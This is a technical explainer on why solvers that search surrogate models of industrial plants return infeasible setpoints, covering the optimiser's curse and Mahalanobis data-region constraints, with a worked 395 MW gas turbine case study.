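# Why optimisers that search learned surrogate models return plant setpoints that cannot be run in practice

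## How a learned model and a solver are used to choose plant setpoints

Refineries, power stations and chemical plants run at target values called setpoints, such as the temperature at the top of a distillation column, the oxygen level in a furnace's exhaust gas, or the flow of feed into a reactor. An automatic controller moves valves, pumps and dampers to hold each measured value at its setpoint. Because a plant uses fuel and feed around the clock, even a small improvement in its setpoints can be worth a good deal of money over a year. To look for better setpoints, engineers can fit a surrogate model to data. This is a function, such as a neural network, that stands in for the plant or for a slow simulator of it. They then run a solver, an algorithm that searches the model for the inputs with the best predicted result, but some of the settings it returns are impossible to run in the plant.

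According to *MathOptAI.jl* (2025), which describes a software library for placing trained models inside optimisation problems, surrogates are most often used to replace a subsystem that engineers cannot write into the problem directly, for instance because it has no algebraic form or no derivatives.

### From plant records to a setpoint

A surrogate model is trained on months of plant measurements or a batch of simulator runs, arranged as pairs of inputs x and a result y, such as fuel cost per hour. Plant measurements are noisy, and *Surrogate-Based Optimization Techniques for Process Systems Engineering* (Neufang, Pajak and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true response and ε is a random error. Training adjusts the surrogate's internal parameters until its predictions, f̂(x), agree closely with the recorded results.

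The engineers next write an optimisation problem around f̂, with an objective (minimise f̂(x), if y is a cost), lower and upper bounds on every input, and any other known constraints, such as a minimum product purity. A solver then searches for the best inputs that meet these constraints. Some solvers follow the derivatives of f̂, which can be calculated with little computation if f̂ is a neural network. Gradient-free solvers, such as Nelder-Mead, simulated annealing or a genetic algorithm, use only predicted values. Both types optimise only the stated objective. The solution goes to the operators as advice, or directly to the controllers as new setpoints.

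*Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos, 2022) points out that training varies the model's parameters while the data fix the inputs x, whereas the search varies x while the parameters stay fixed. When the data are plant records, every x in the training set came from a plant that was running at the time, so it satisfied the limits set by the physics, the equipment and the habits of the control system without anyone having to write them down. During the search, x has to satisfy only the constraints that the engineers have written.

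The algorithms that Neufang and colleagues compare repeatedly try a candidate on the real system, add the result to the data and refit the model. A project that starts from a fixed archive of plant records may fit the model only once, in which case no new measurements correct it before the resulting setpoints reach the plant.

Such an archive records different kinds of quantity together, as in the case of a fired heater, which burns gas to warm oil flowing through tubes. Operators choose the setpoints for the oil's outlet temperature and the oxygen in the exhaust gas, so these are the solver's decision variables. The temperature of the incoming oil and the weather are disturbances, which affect the result but which operators don't choose. The stack temperature is a measured consequence of everything else, and operators cannot set it directly.

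In the data file, every variable is a column of numbers, whether or not operators can set it. If an engineer gives the surrogate stack temperature as an input, the fit may well improve, because stack temperature rises and falls with fuel use. But a solver that can vary every input will then lower the stack temperature to reduce predicted fuel use, and return a target that no one can act on. Disturbances should be inputs to the surrogate, but the search should hold them at their current or forecast values.

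### The control layers below the optimiser

A new setpoint passes through several layers of control before anything on the plant moves. Skogestad and Krishnamoorthy (2020), in *Overview of Online Process Optimization Approaches*, arrange these layers by time scale. The bottom layer consists of feedback loops, which act within seconds or minutes. Each loop measures a single quantity, compares it with its setpoint and adjusts a valve. It usually calculates the adjustment with the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) rule, which uses the present error, the running total of the error and its rate of change.

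Supervisory control sits above them and coordinates many loops over minutes to hours. Its best-known form is model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a dynamic model to forecast the plant's behaviour a short time ahead. It finds the sequence of moves that brings the measured values closest to their setpoints without excessive movement, applies the first move, and repeats the calculation at the next time step.

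Real-time optimisation (RTO) comes next, and it works over hours. It recomputes the economic setpoints of the running plant from a model and fresh measurements. Skogestad and Krishnamoorthy write its objective as a cost per unit of time:

J = (price of feed × feed flow) + (price of energy × energy use) − (price of product × product flow)

Real-time optimisation (RTO) minimises an objective J subject to limits on product quality, emissions and equipment. In conventional RTO, the software waits until the plant is steady, adjusts the model's parameters and disturbance estimates to match the measurements, and then solves for the new best steady state.

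The optimiser therefore sends targets to the layers below it and does not move valves itself. The plant reaches those targets only if the lower layers can bring it there. *Understand Advanced Process Control*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes the same dependence of each layer on the one beneath it.

Conventional real-time optimisation (RTO) relies on detailed physical models. Skogestad and Krishnamoorthy observe that plants use it less than one would expect, with some use in ethylene production and refineries but little elsewhere. The cost of building and updating the model is first on their list of reasons, and they mention machine-learned surrogates as one of the possible fixes. A surrogate does not fix a later problem on the list, which is that a plant can break a limit while moving to a steady state that satisfies all of them.

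### Feasible, accurate, operable

Three things about the solver's answer are worth checking separately: whether it satisfies the written constraints, whether the surrogate's prediction is accurate at that point, and whether the plant can reach the point and hold it.

An answer is mathematically feasible if it satisfies every bound and constraint in the optimisation problem. A competent solver will verify this to many decimal places, but only for the problem as written. The surrogate's accuracy depends on whether the answer lies in the data region, the part of input space that the training data cover well enough for engineers to rely on the surrogate. An answer is operable if the real plant, with its equipment, physics and controllers, can reach it and stay there.

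A setpoint can have one of these properties without the others. The heater may run steadily at a setting where it burns 5% more fuel than the surrogate predicted, so the setting is operable but the prediction is poor. Or the surrogate may predict fuel use correctly at an outlet temperature that the heater can hold only with its fuel valve fully open. The next batch of cold oil will then pull the temperature below target, because the controller cannot open the valve any further. Setpoints can also conflict when the optimiser sends more of them than there are free valves to act on. The solver checks only the first property, and an engineer can infer very little about the other two from that check.

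### Why bounds on each variable are not enough

The easiest constraint to write is a box, which limits each input to the range between its lowest and highest recorded values. This is less cautious than it looks, because physics and control both tie plant variables together. For example, a heater needs more fuel when it has more oil to warm, and a feedback loop adjusts the fuel flow to match. The two flows therefore rise and fall together in the records, and the data fill only a thin diagonal band across the box.

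Suppose two inputs follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Draw the ellipse that contains, say, 99% of the data, and then the smallest box around that ellipse. The ellipse fills a share of the box equal to

(π/4) × √(1 − ρ²)

With two uncorrelated inputs, the ellipse that contains the data fills 79% of its bounding box. The share falls to 25% at a correlation of ρ = 0.95 and to 11% at ρ = 0.99. With ten uncorrelated inputs, the corresponding ellipsoid fills only about 0.25% of its box, and if those inputs form five pairs, each with a correlation of 0.95, it fills about 0.0007%. These figures are rough because real plant data rarely form neat ellipsoids, but the share still shrinks as inputs are added and correlations strengthen. A solver that can search the whole box is therefore searching a region that contains almost no data.

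Distance from the mean does not reveal the problem either, unless it accounts for correlation. For the pair of inputs with correlation 0.95, one setting, which the plant has been near many times, puts both inputs two standard deviations above their means. Another, which the plant has never been near, puts the first input two standard deviations above its mean and the second two below. Both settings lie inside the box, at the same Euclidean distance from the centre. The Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance from the mean by the variances and correlations of the variables, is about 2.0 for the first setting and 12.6 for the second.

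For the heater, the far corner is full oil flow with minimum fuel. An energy balance would rule this out, but a surrogate fitted to the records doesn't contain one. Many functions fit the diagonal band equally well but give different predictions in the corner, and which one training produces depends on the form of the model and on chance. A solver set to find high output at low fuel cost would also move towards that corner. Something very similar happened with a surrogate of a 395 MW gas turbine.

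### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the best prediction introduces a bias even without such corners. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this bias the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose that N settings are equally good, and that the surrogate's prediction for each is the true value plus an error drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each prediction is unbiased, but the solver returns the setting with the highest prediction, which is the one with the largest error. The predicted value of that setting therefore exceeds its true value, on average, by the expected maximum of N draws. If F(t) is the probability that one error is below t, the probability that all N are below t is F(t)^N. For any fixed t, this shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the largest error tends to increase with N.

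Smith and Winkler's figures, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), give an average overestimate of 0.85σ for three alternatives and 1.54σ for ten. The table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51σ for a hundred. For larger numbers, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum, in units of σ, as (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which gives 3.2σ for a thousand settings and 4.9σ for a million. The overestimate grows slowly, but a solver can try a great many settings. If a surrogate predicts fuel cost with an error of 0.5%, the best-looking of a thousand equal settings will appear to save about 1.6% but will actually save nothing.

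The bias can arise even when the settings are not equally good. Ben-Haim's short proof assumes only that each estimate is unbiased given the true values. Let A be the setting with the highest estimate and B the setting that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. B is the same setting whatever the errors are, so its average error is zero, and A's average error is therefore zero or more.

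The bias is largest when the settings are equally good. When one is clearly better than the rest, the solver tends to choose it because it is better. The bias shrinks as the settings differ more, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three alternatives spaced one σ apart, their original paper gave an average overestimate of 0.22σ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction* raised this to 0.54σ, after a reader led them to an error in their simulation. At a spacing of two σ, the overestimate is still 0.21σ.

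Selection adds less bias when settings share errors. If a surrogate is too optimistic about every setting by the same amount, the ranking is unaffected and selection adds no bias. Neighbouring settings in a smooth surrogate have nearly the same error, so ten thousand evaluations in a small region amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent draws. The figures above are therefore a better guide to how the bias grows than to its size at a particular plant.

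So far, the curse distorts the forecast more than the choice. If errors are equally large everywhere, the top-rated setting is still a sensible choice, even though it will tend to perform worse than predicted. When errors grow with distance from the data, as they usually do, the choice suffers too. Suppose a hundred settings near the data are equally good and have prediction errors with σ = 1, while a hundred settings far from the data are all truly worse by 3 and have errors with σ = 3. The highest prediction among the near settings will be about 2.5 above their true value. The highest among the far settings will be about 7.5 above theirs, which is 4.5 above the true value of the near settings. The optimiser will therefore usually choose a far setting, and the plant will perform 3 worse than it could have.

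The same kind of search has been measured in aircraft design. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) let optimisers query a surrogate that estimates a wing's lift-to-drag ratio in about a second, then checked chosen wings with a flow simulation that took about 30 processor-core hours on average. Each wing has 38 variables, and the optimisers can set each one anywhere within 3.5 standard deviations of its mean. These limits contain 93% of the designs in the dataset but still leave ample room for extrapolation.

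In one set of runs, the reference simulation could not score most of the wings that the surrogate predicted to be best. The optimiser made 4,096 surrogate predictions and sent the 32 best wings to the simulation. None of them returned a valid score at the lowest of three lift settings, 26% did at the middle setting, and 37% did at the highest. When the optimiser also used the simulation results to guide later proposals, the rates rose to 4% at the lowest setting and 77% at the other two. A failure means that the automatic meshing and flow calculation produced no usable number. The wing may still be physically possible, and about a third of the wings that had failed at the meshing stage could be meshed with different numerical settings.

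Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that combines each estimate with a prior expectation, which moves the most extreme estimates back towards ordinary values. Ben-Haim notes that the correction works but asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. This is hard to answer for a plant surrogate, because the correction has to be strongest far from the data, where the data cannot be used to determine the size of the error.

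### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Engineers normally judge a surrogate on a test set, records they keep out of training. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the result that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect. A test R² of 0.99 can make a surrogate seem safe to optimise.

Test records come from the same operating history as the training records, so R² averages the model's error over conditions in which the plant has already run. The solver returns a single point, chosen because its prediction is extreme, and that point may lie where neither set has any records. R² may therefore be a poor guide to the error at that point. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (2015) contrasts learning, where researchers evaluate a model on the distribution that produced its training data, with optimisation, which seeks the best point anywhere. One of its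 examples is choosing which people in a network to reach first so that a message spreads furthest. Even when every learned link strength is within a tiny fraction of the true value, the best choice according to the surrogate can be a poor one on the real network.

The optimiser's curse can also occur inside the data region, even when R² is high. An R² of 0.99 means that the typical error is a tenth of the standard deviation of the result. Among a thousand equally good settings, the prediction for the best-looking one would then be about 0.32 standard deviations better than its true result. On a plant that already runs fairly well, the real gain available may be no larger than that.

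*WingBench* directly tests whether a good score on ordinary data carries over to the points that an optimiser picks. Yang and colleagues trained standard classifiers to predict which wings would fail in simulation, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success (0.5 is chance). In cross-validation on the source data, the classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71. On wings that the optimisers had proposed, they scored 0.41 to 0.75, and at the lowest lift setting none did appreciably better than chance. The classifiers were mediocre even on the source data, so this is weaker evidence than the same test with an excellent model would provide. Still, the cross-validation scores did not indicate how the classifiers would perform on the proposed wings.

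The optimism in an optimiser's estimated cost is related to overfitting, in which a model matches the noise in its training data. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) treats the case in which the same sample is used both to choose a decision and to estimate its cost. By Jensen's inequality, the lowest estimated cost is, on average, no higher than the lowest true cost, so the estimate is too optimistic for the same reason that a model's score on its training data is. A fresh test set corrects the training score because it was not used to fit the model, and a fresh evaluation at the optimum corrects the estimated cost in the same way.

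### Conditions for using a surrogate, and the verification problem

In *Formulating data-driven surrogate models for process optimization*, Misener and Biegler set two conditions for using a surrogate in process optimisation. Engineers must be able to confine the surrogate to a region where it does not extrapolate with large errors, and they must avoid overfitting. Misener and Biegler say that if these conditions are not met, a small change in the data or operating conditions can move the optimum a long way. A data-region constraint confines the surrogate by keeping the solver's answer inside the region covered by the training data. Schweidtmann and colleagues list several ways to build one, including the convex hull of the training points (the smallest convex shape that contains them all) and a penalty on distance from the data.

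How much damage extrapolation does also depends on how much of the plant the surrogate replaces. Misener and Biegler distinguish three levels:

- A single surrogate for the whole plant has few inputs and is easy to optimise, but outside its data it will probably violate conservation of mass and energy.
- Surrogates for separate units, such as a reactor or a column, leave the balances between units in the equations. They may still break the balances inside a unit.
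- Surrogates for physical properties alone keep the balances intact in every unit, at the price of a much larger problem for the solver.

Models fitted directly to plant records tend to be whole-plant models, or close to it, because the records contain inputs and outputs but no equations.

Neither condition shows that a particular answer is right. That requires checking whether the best point of the surrogate f̂ is also the best point of the truth model, the detailed model that the surrogate replaced. Misener and Biegler call this the verification problem. The check is needed because f̂ may have an artificial minimum, a low point that the truth model does not have. Published studies have not always made this check. *A Robust Scientific Machine Learning for Optimization* (2022) reviews earlier process studies and finds optima that nobody had shown to represent the real system, alongside a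 few that had been compared with the detailed model, in one case with a difference of about 3%.

An engineer can at least evaluate the truth model at the surrogate's optimum, which will expose a bad prediction but won't show whether a better setting lies elsewhere. To search for better settings, an engineer can use the trust region filter method described by Misener and Biegler. Instead of relying on one surrogate for the whole space, the algorithm fits a local surrogate around the current point and limits how far the next trial may move. It then samples the truth model and updates the surrogate before continuing. The limit, called a step-size trust region, widens or narrows according to how accurate the last prediction was. If the truth model is smooth, the method provably converges to a local optimum of the truth model, whatever type of surrogate it uses.

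That guarantee needs a truth model that the algorithm can call repeatedly, and Misener and Biegler leave noise and model mismatch to future research. An engineer who has only plant records has to use the plant itself as the truth model, which is harder. Each check means moving running equipment to a new setting, waiting for it to settle and taking a noisy measurement. The controllers also have to be able to hold the setting until the measurement is complete.

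## A 395 MW gas turbine: the solver picks minimum fuel at near-full power

A gas turbine burns natural gas in compressed air and expands the hot gases through a turbine that drives the compressor and a generator. To produce more power, it must burn more fuel. In *Domain-Informed Operation Excellence of Gas Turbine System with Machine Learning*, Ashraf, Keshavarzzadeh and colleagues (2025) fitted neural networks to the records of a 395 MW turbine, then used a solver to search them for the most efficient way to produce 390 MW. With only box bounds on the inputs, the solver returned the lowest fuel flow in the records, about what the turbine burns at 185 MW.

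### The networks and the optimisation problem

The networks have nine inputs. Three are the temperature, pressure and humidity of the outside air, and two are the pressure and temperature of the air leaving the compressor. The other four are the fuel flow, the fuel's temperature at the combustion chamber, the gas temperature at the outlet of a fuel heater, and the temperature of the exhaust entering a boiler that recovers its heat.

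One network predicts power from these inputs, another predicts thermal efficiency (the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity), and the third predicts heat rate (the kilojoules of fuel energy the turbine uses per kilowatt-hour of electricity). All three are small, with a single hidden layer of 16 or 31 neurons. Ashraf and colleagues trained them on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest.

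Test accuracy was high. The power network had an R² of 1.0 after rounding and a root-mean-square error of 1.16 MW. For efficiency, the R² was 0.96 and the error was 0.40 percentage points. For heat rate, they were 0.97 and 99 kJ/kWh.

The optimisation problem was then:

minimise −f_TE(x) + f_THR(x)

subject to (f_Power(x) − P_set)² < ε and x^L ≤ x ≤ x^U

Here f_TE, f_THR and f_Power are the networks for efficiency, heat rate and power, P_set is the grid's power demand, and ε is a small tolerance. Each of the two terms in the objective is scaled so that its lowest recorded value is 0 and its highest is 1. Ashraf and colleagues kept the weather inputs close to their means, because the weather hardly changes while operators adjust the load.

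They solved the problem with SNOPT, a solver that uses derivatives to build and solve a series of simpler quadratic problems. They ran it from the same starting points with and without a constraint, based on the Mahalanobis distance, that keeps solutions within the region covered by the data.

### Two answers for 390 MW

| | Recorded range | Without the data-region constraint | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
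| Fuel flow (lb/s) | 29–50 | 28.56 | 47.4 |
| Efficiency (%) | 32.69–42.97 | 47.80 | 43.02 |
| Heat rate (kJ/kWh) | 8,377–11,022 | 6,793 | 8,447 |

The figure of 28.56 lb/s is the recorded minimum before rounding, so the unconstrained answer is mathematically feasible. Every input is within its bounds, and the power network's prediction satisfies the power constraint. The turbine's efficiency at this setpoint would be nearly five points higher than any on record for it.

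Ashraf and colleagues attribute this partly to the "greedy" nature of solvers, which optimise only the stated objective. They repeated the search from 185 to 395 MW in 15 MW steps, at three air temperatures. Without the data-region constraint, the solver returned a fuel flow of 28.56 lb/s at almost every power level, even as power more than doubled. Compressor discharge pressure still rose with power, as it does on the real machine.

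The constrained answer is far more believable, but it shows little improvement over the recorded data. Its predicted efficiency is 0.05 points above the recorded maximum, well within the network's typical error, and its heat rate is slightly worse than the recorded best. It may still be better than the turbine's usual performance at 390 MW, but comparing it with the extremes of the whole dataset doesn't show whether it is.

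### Checking the answers with an energy balance

Ashraf and colleagues do not report the following check, which is calculated from the published figures. A kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kJ, so efficiency (as a fraction) multiplied by heat rate must equal 3,600 kJ/kWh at every operating point.

| | Efficiency | Heat rate (kJ/kWh) | Product (kJ/kWh) | Difference from 3,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best recorded values | 42.97% | 8,377 | 3,600 | 0.0% |
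| 305 MW, constrained | 40.98% | 8,820 | 3,614 | +0.4% |
| 390 MW, constrained | 43.02% | 8,447 | 3,634 | +0.9% |
| 390 MW, unconstrained | 47.80% | 6,793 | 3,247 | −9.8% |

The constrained answers miss by less than 1%, about as expected from the networks' test errors, but the unconstrained answer misses by almost 10%. Its predicted efficiency implies a heat rate of 7,531 kJ/kWh. The heat-rate network predicts 738 kJ/kWh less, a gap more than seven times that network's typical test error.

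The fuel flow is even further out. The constrained optimum produces 390 MW at 8,447 kJ/kWh, which requires 915 MW of heat. Its fuel flow is 47.4 lb/s (21.5 kg/s), so each kilogram must supply about 42.6 MJ. The average power, efficiency and fuel flow in the records imply almost the same heating value, about 43 MJ/kg.

At 42.6 MJ/kg, a fuel flow of 28.56 lb/s supplies about 551 MW of heat. The turbine would need an efficiency of roughly 71% to make 390 MW of electricity from that. It would need 42 lb/s of fuel at the 47.80% efficiency predicted by the efficiency network, and 38 lb/s at the heat rate predicted by the heat-rate network. The three networks' predictions at the solver's chosen point are therefore inconsistent with one another and with the physics.

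A richer fuel would not make the solver's answer realistic. Park, Moon and Kim (2021), in *Advanced Control to Improve the Ramp-Rate of a Gas Turbine*, simulate a smaller turbine that burns natural gas with a heating value of 49.3 MJ/kg. With that gas, the required efficiency would still be about 61%. At 185 MW, the same 28.56 lb/s implies an efficiency of about 34%, which is within the recorded range. The fuel flow the solver picks is therefore realistic at the bottom of the power range and becomes less so as power rises.

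### Why accurate networks allowed this

Fuel flow and compressor discharge pressure move together in the records, as the heater's fuel and oil flows do, so a network can predict power to within about 1 MW mostly from the pressure. Ashraf and colleagues used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each input contributed to the power network's predictions, and found that compressor discharge pressure and temperature contributed most.

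This suggests that the solver kept the pressure high to satisfy the power constraint, then cut the fuel flow to improve the predicted efficiency. The efficiency network had probably learned the correct effect of small cuts, because higher efficiency means burning less fuel for the same power. But the problem limited these cuts only through the lower bound on fuel flow, so the solver went all the way to that bound.

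An engineer could have excluded the answer with one more equation:

power = efficiency × fuel flow × heating value

Dropping the heat-rate network and calculating heat rate from efficiency would also help, because the objective counts the same quantity twice and the two networks' predictions can conflict. Misener and Biegler's warning that whole-plant surrogates can violate conservation of energy applies directly here. But an energy balance wouldn't keep the solver near the data. The solver might settle on 42 lb/s at a predicted efficiency of 47.8%, which balances but is well beyond anything the turbine has achieved. Capping predicted efficiency at the recorded maximum would be even weaker, because the solver could still pair minimum fuel with nearly full power.

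### The Mahalanobis constraint

The constraint that Ashraf and colleagues added is a single inequality:

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ τ²

The vector μ contains the mean of each input. The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each input and describes how the inputs vary together. The left-hand side is the squared Mahalanobis distance of x from the mean, and τ is the largest distance the engineer will accept. The constraint keeps the solver inside an ellipsoid centred on the mean and stretched along the directions in which the plant normally varies.

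With two inputs the formula is short enough to work by hand. Let z₁ and z₂ be the number of standard deviations by which each input differs from its mean, and let ρ be their correlation. The squared distance is then

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

The two settings from the earlier example are (+2, +2) and (+2, −2) in this notation, with ρ = 0.95. For (+2, +2), the numerator is 4 − 7.6 + 4 = 0.4 and the denominator is 0.0975, so d is about 2.0. For (+2, −2), the middle term changes sign, so the numerator is 15.6 and d is about 12.6. With τ = 3, the solver could use (+2, +2) but not (+2, −2).

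The distances differ so much because the data have a standard deviation of √(1 + ρ), or 1.40, along the diagonal but only √(1 − ρ), or 0.22, across it. The unconstrained answer for the turbine is also well off the diagonal. It sets fuel flow 1.8 standard deviations below its mean at a power near the top of the range, where compressor discharge pressure is normally high.

The constraint takes little computation because its derivatives are simple and the region it allows is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points stays within the region. However, it treats the records as one ellipsoidal cloud, an assumption that other types of data-region constraint avoid.

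Ashraf and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.9 and explain a distance of 1 as one standard deviation from the mean. That holds only for a single input, because distances grow with the number of inputs. With nine inputs, the average squared distance of the training records is about 9, so a typical record is about 3 from the mean. If the inputs were jointly normal, only about 0.02% of records would lie within 0.9.

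The published answer does not fit this tolerance either. A point's Mahalanobis distance is always at least the number of standard deviations between any one of its inputs and that input's mean. The constrained fuel flow of 47.4 lb/s is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of 39, so the distance must be at least about 1.5. Either the software measured distance on some other scale, or the answer breaks the constraint as printed. An engineer who copied 0.9 into the formula would confine the solver to the middle of the data and find no solution at 390 MW.

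To judge whether their answers could be implemented, Ashraf and colleagues plotted them against ellipses drawn around pairs of variables in the plant data. The unconstrained answer lies outside the ellipses and the constrained one inside. This confirms that the constraint worked, but it is not independent evidence that the turbine can run at the constrained settings, because the ellipses and the constraint come from the same correlations. The energy balance is better evidence because it was not built into the solver.

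### Power beyond the training data

Ashraf and colleagues also tested whether the constraint could support extrapolation. They retrained the networks on records up to 380 MW, held out the records from 381 to 395 MW, and searched for settings at 385, 390 and 395 MW. They set the upper bounds on the process variables as high as 1.8 on the 0–1 scale, so a variable could exceed its recorded maximum by up to 80% of its recorded range.

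With the constraint, the solver raised fuel flow and compressor discharge pressure beyond their range in the training data, to points close to the held-out records. Predicted efficiency was 42.78% at 385 MW and 42.90% at 395 MW. Without the constraint, the answers again fell outside the ellipses. This result is useful because the solver had to leave the training range, and the constraint still steered it towards conditions the turbine had reached.

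The turbine has a capacity of 395 MW and had already run at the powers tested, although the paper describes the exercise as operating beyond the design limit, which it puts at 380 MW in this case. The test goes at most 4% beyond the training data in power, and it shows that correlations can be extended that far. It does not show whether the turbine could exceed 395 MW, since there are no records to check that against.

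The ellipsoid is elongated along the existing trend, so loosening τ lets the solver move a long way in that direction. At a correlation of 0.95, moving from (+2, +2) to (+3, +3) increases the Mahalanobis distance only from 2.0 to 3.0. A real turbine may be unable to follow the trend that far, for instance because a component has reached its temperature limit or the compressor can't take in any more air, and the covariance matrix doesn't capture either limit.

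Ashraf and colleagues also had to tune the tolerance for each power target. They tried different values until the answer met the power constraint and fell inside the ellipses. The final values were 0.4 for 385 MW, 0.45 for 390 MW and 0.6 for 395 MW.

The paper then tests the robustness of the answers by adding small random changes to the inputs and recalculating the predictions. With the constraint, the intervals for heat rate were ±40 kJ/kWh at 385 MW and ±36 kJ/kWh at 395 MW, compared with ±41 or ±42 kJ/kWh without it. The paper notes that the unconstrained intervals are slightly wider, but an operator would be unlikely to reject an answer over so small a difference. The test measures how sharply the network's predictions change around a point, and predictions that change gradually can still be badly wrong.

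The networks' prediction intervals may also be unreliable at a solver's answer. Ashraf and colleagues calculated them by conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the errors on held-back records. Its guarantee holds only for new points that statistically resemble those records, and a solver's answer does not resemble them.

### Which inputs an operator can set

Even the constrained answer is a list of nine values, most of which operators cannot enter into a control system. In the usual control scheme for a large gas turbine, as Park and colleagues describe it, one PID controller adjusts the fuel flow to hold the shaft speed constant. Another adjusts the angle of the inlet guide vanes, movable blades that regulate how much air enters the compressor, to keep the exhaust temperature on a planned curve. The curve gives a target exhaust temperature for each compressor discharge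 pressure, because the temperature that matters, at the turbine inlet, is difficult to measure.

In this arrangement the controller measures compressor discharge pressure. Both this pressure and the discharge temperature depend on the air flow, the weather and the rest of the machine. The three weather inputs are disturbances. The fuel heater may have its own setpoint, which would give operators some influence over the two fuel temperatures. Operators can change the exhaust temperature by changing its curve, but the nine inputs don't include the vane angle that the controller would use to follow that curve.

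Once the operators have chosen the power, they can't set the fuel flow independently. If the turbine produces less power than its load requires, the shaft slows down and the controller adds fuel. In Park and colleagues' control scheme, a request for 390 MW on 28.56 lb/s of fuel would therefore fail almost at once, because the speed controller would raise the fuel flow. If something prevented this, the turbine could not carry the load.

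The turbine also has less room for improvement near full power than a search over nine inputs suggests. In the turbine that Park and colleagues model, the vanes are fully open and the air flow is at its maximum at full load, so the controller cannot get more air by opening them further. At 390 MW out of 395, the Mahalanobis constraint may describe well a state in which the turbine can run, but an engineer still has to work out which setpoints, if any, would produce it.

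### What "verified" meant at two other plants

*Neural Network-enabled Domain-consistent Robust Optimisation for Global CO2 Reduction Potential* (Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem at a larger scale, in a 1,180 MW combined-cycle plant. The plant has two 395 MW gas turbines, whose exhaust heat makes steam for a third turbine. One of the gas turbines is probably the machine from the single-turbine study, because its recorded ranges are almost identical.

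The dataset contains 577 observations, each an average over 15 minutes. Separate networks model each turbine and the whole plant. The inputs to the plant-level networks are the power and heat rate of each turbine, plus the efficiency of the two gas turbines. The solver first chooses these values for a given total power, although they are all results of running the plant. A second search then looks for conditions in each turbine that would produce them.

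Without a Mahalanobis constraint, the solver again returned solutions with predicted efficiencies and heat rates beyond the plant's recorded ranges. At 950 MW, the fuel flow and compressor discharge pressure for one gas turbine were well outside the region covered by the records. Ashraf and colleagues report that the solutions found with the constraint gave a "verified" mean efficiency gain of 0.76 percentage points across two power levels, 950 and 1,090 MW.

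In the paper's verification, the predicted efficiencies and heat rates agreed with plant data to within 0.5%. The gain was calculated by comparing the optimised efficiency with the plant's operation at the same power. The paper does not describe a trial in which operators moved the plant to the new settings and measured the change.

A match in the records suggests that the plant has run in a similar state, but it can't show how much of the 0.76 points an operator could obtain, because two periods at the same power can differ in weather and equipment condition as well as in setpoints. The optimiser's curse may also account for some of the gain. The paper's estimate that the world's gas plants could avoid 26 million tonnes of CO₂ a year is based on this comparison at one plant.

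A study of a 660 MW coal plant earlier the same year did include a trial. In *Domain Consistent Industrial Decarbonisation of Global Coal Power Plants*, Ashraf, Dua and Debnath (2025) trained XGBoost models, which sum the predictions of many decision trees, on 1,278 hourly averages. Their data-region constraint was simpler than the Mahalanobis distance. They scaled each variable from 0 to 1 and required the scaled values of strongly correlated variables to be within a set tolerance of each other. For example, with a tolerance of 0.1 and a scaled steam pressure of 0.8, scaled air flow had to be between 0.7 and 0.9.

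Ashraf and colleagues measured the effect with the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which increases as two distributions grow apart. For steam pressure and air flow, it was 0.13 in the records used as starting points and 30.2 in the answers found without the constraint. With the constraint, it stayed below 1 at tolerances up to 0.15 and rose as high as 6.6 at looser ones. They describe the unconstrained answers as "mathematically feasible" but unsuitable for the plant's existing control layer.

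For the trial, operators held the running plant close to the recommended values while the team recorded ten-minute averages. This tested whether the plant could run at those values as well as whether the predictions were accurate. In some cases, coal flow and steam pressure were harder to control and varied more than the other variables, because six mills supply the furnace with coal, each with its own limit, and starting another mill disturbs combustion. The recommended values still stayed within the measured 95% intervals.

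The paper reports a mean efficiency gain of 0.64 percentage points and a mean reduction in heat rate of 93 kJ/kWh, but the baseline for these gains is less clear. The results compare each measured value with the model's prediction, and do not give the plant's efficiency just before the trial. In one case, the model predicted an efficiency of 40.82% and the plant reached 42.43%, about 1.6 points higher. The 0.64 points may therefore be the average amount by which the plant beat the model's predictions, rather than its own earlier performance. The trial is good evidence that operators could hold the recommended conditions, but weaker evidence for the size of the saving.

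### When the constrained answer still beats every record

The surrogate can still be too optimistic inside the ellipsoid allowed by a Mahalanobis constraint. *Data-driven Bi-level Optimization of Thermal Power Systems with embedded Artificial Neural Networks* (Ansar, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applies this constraint to a 395 MW gas turbine in a nested problem, where the outer level maximises power and the inner level minimises heat rate. The paper replaces the inner problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, equations and inequalities that an optimum normally satisfies, so that the solver can handle both levels at once.

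In this study the tolerance is a percentile, which is easier to interpret than 0.9. A setting of 89% means 89% of the reference data lie within the permitted distance. Ansar and colleagues tried every whole percentage from 75 to 95, and the solver, IPOPT, found a solution at ten of the 21 levels. It succeeded at 75%, failed at 76%, succeeded at 77% and 78%, and failed at every level from 90% upwards.

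These failures probably come more from the solver than from the turbine. A continuous heat-rate function has a minimum over a closed, bounded region, so there should be an inner solution at every level. But IPOPT searches locally and can stop before it satisfies the optimality conditions. Ansar and colleagues list the difficulty of tuning τ as a limitation of their method.

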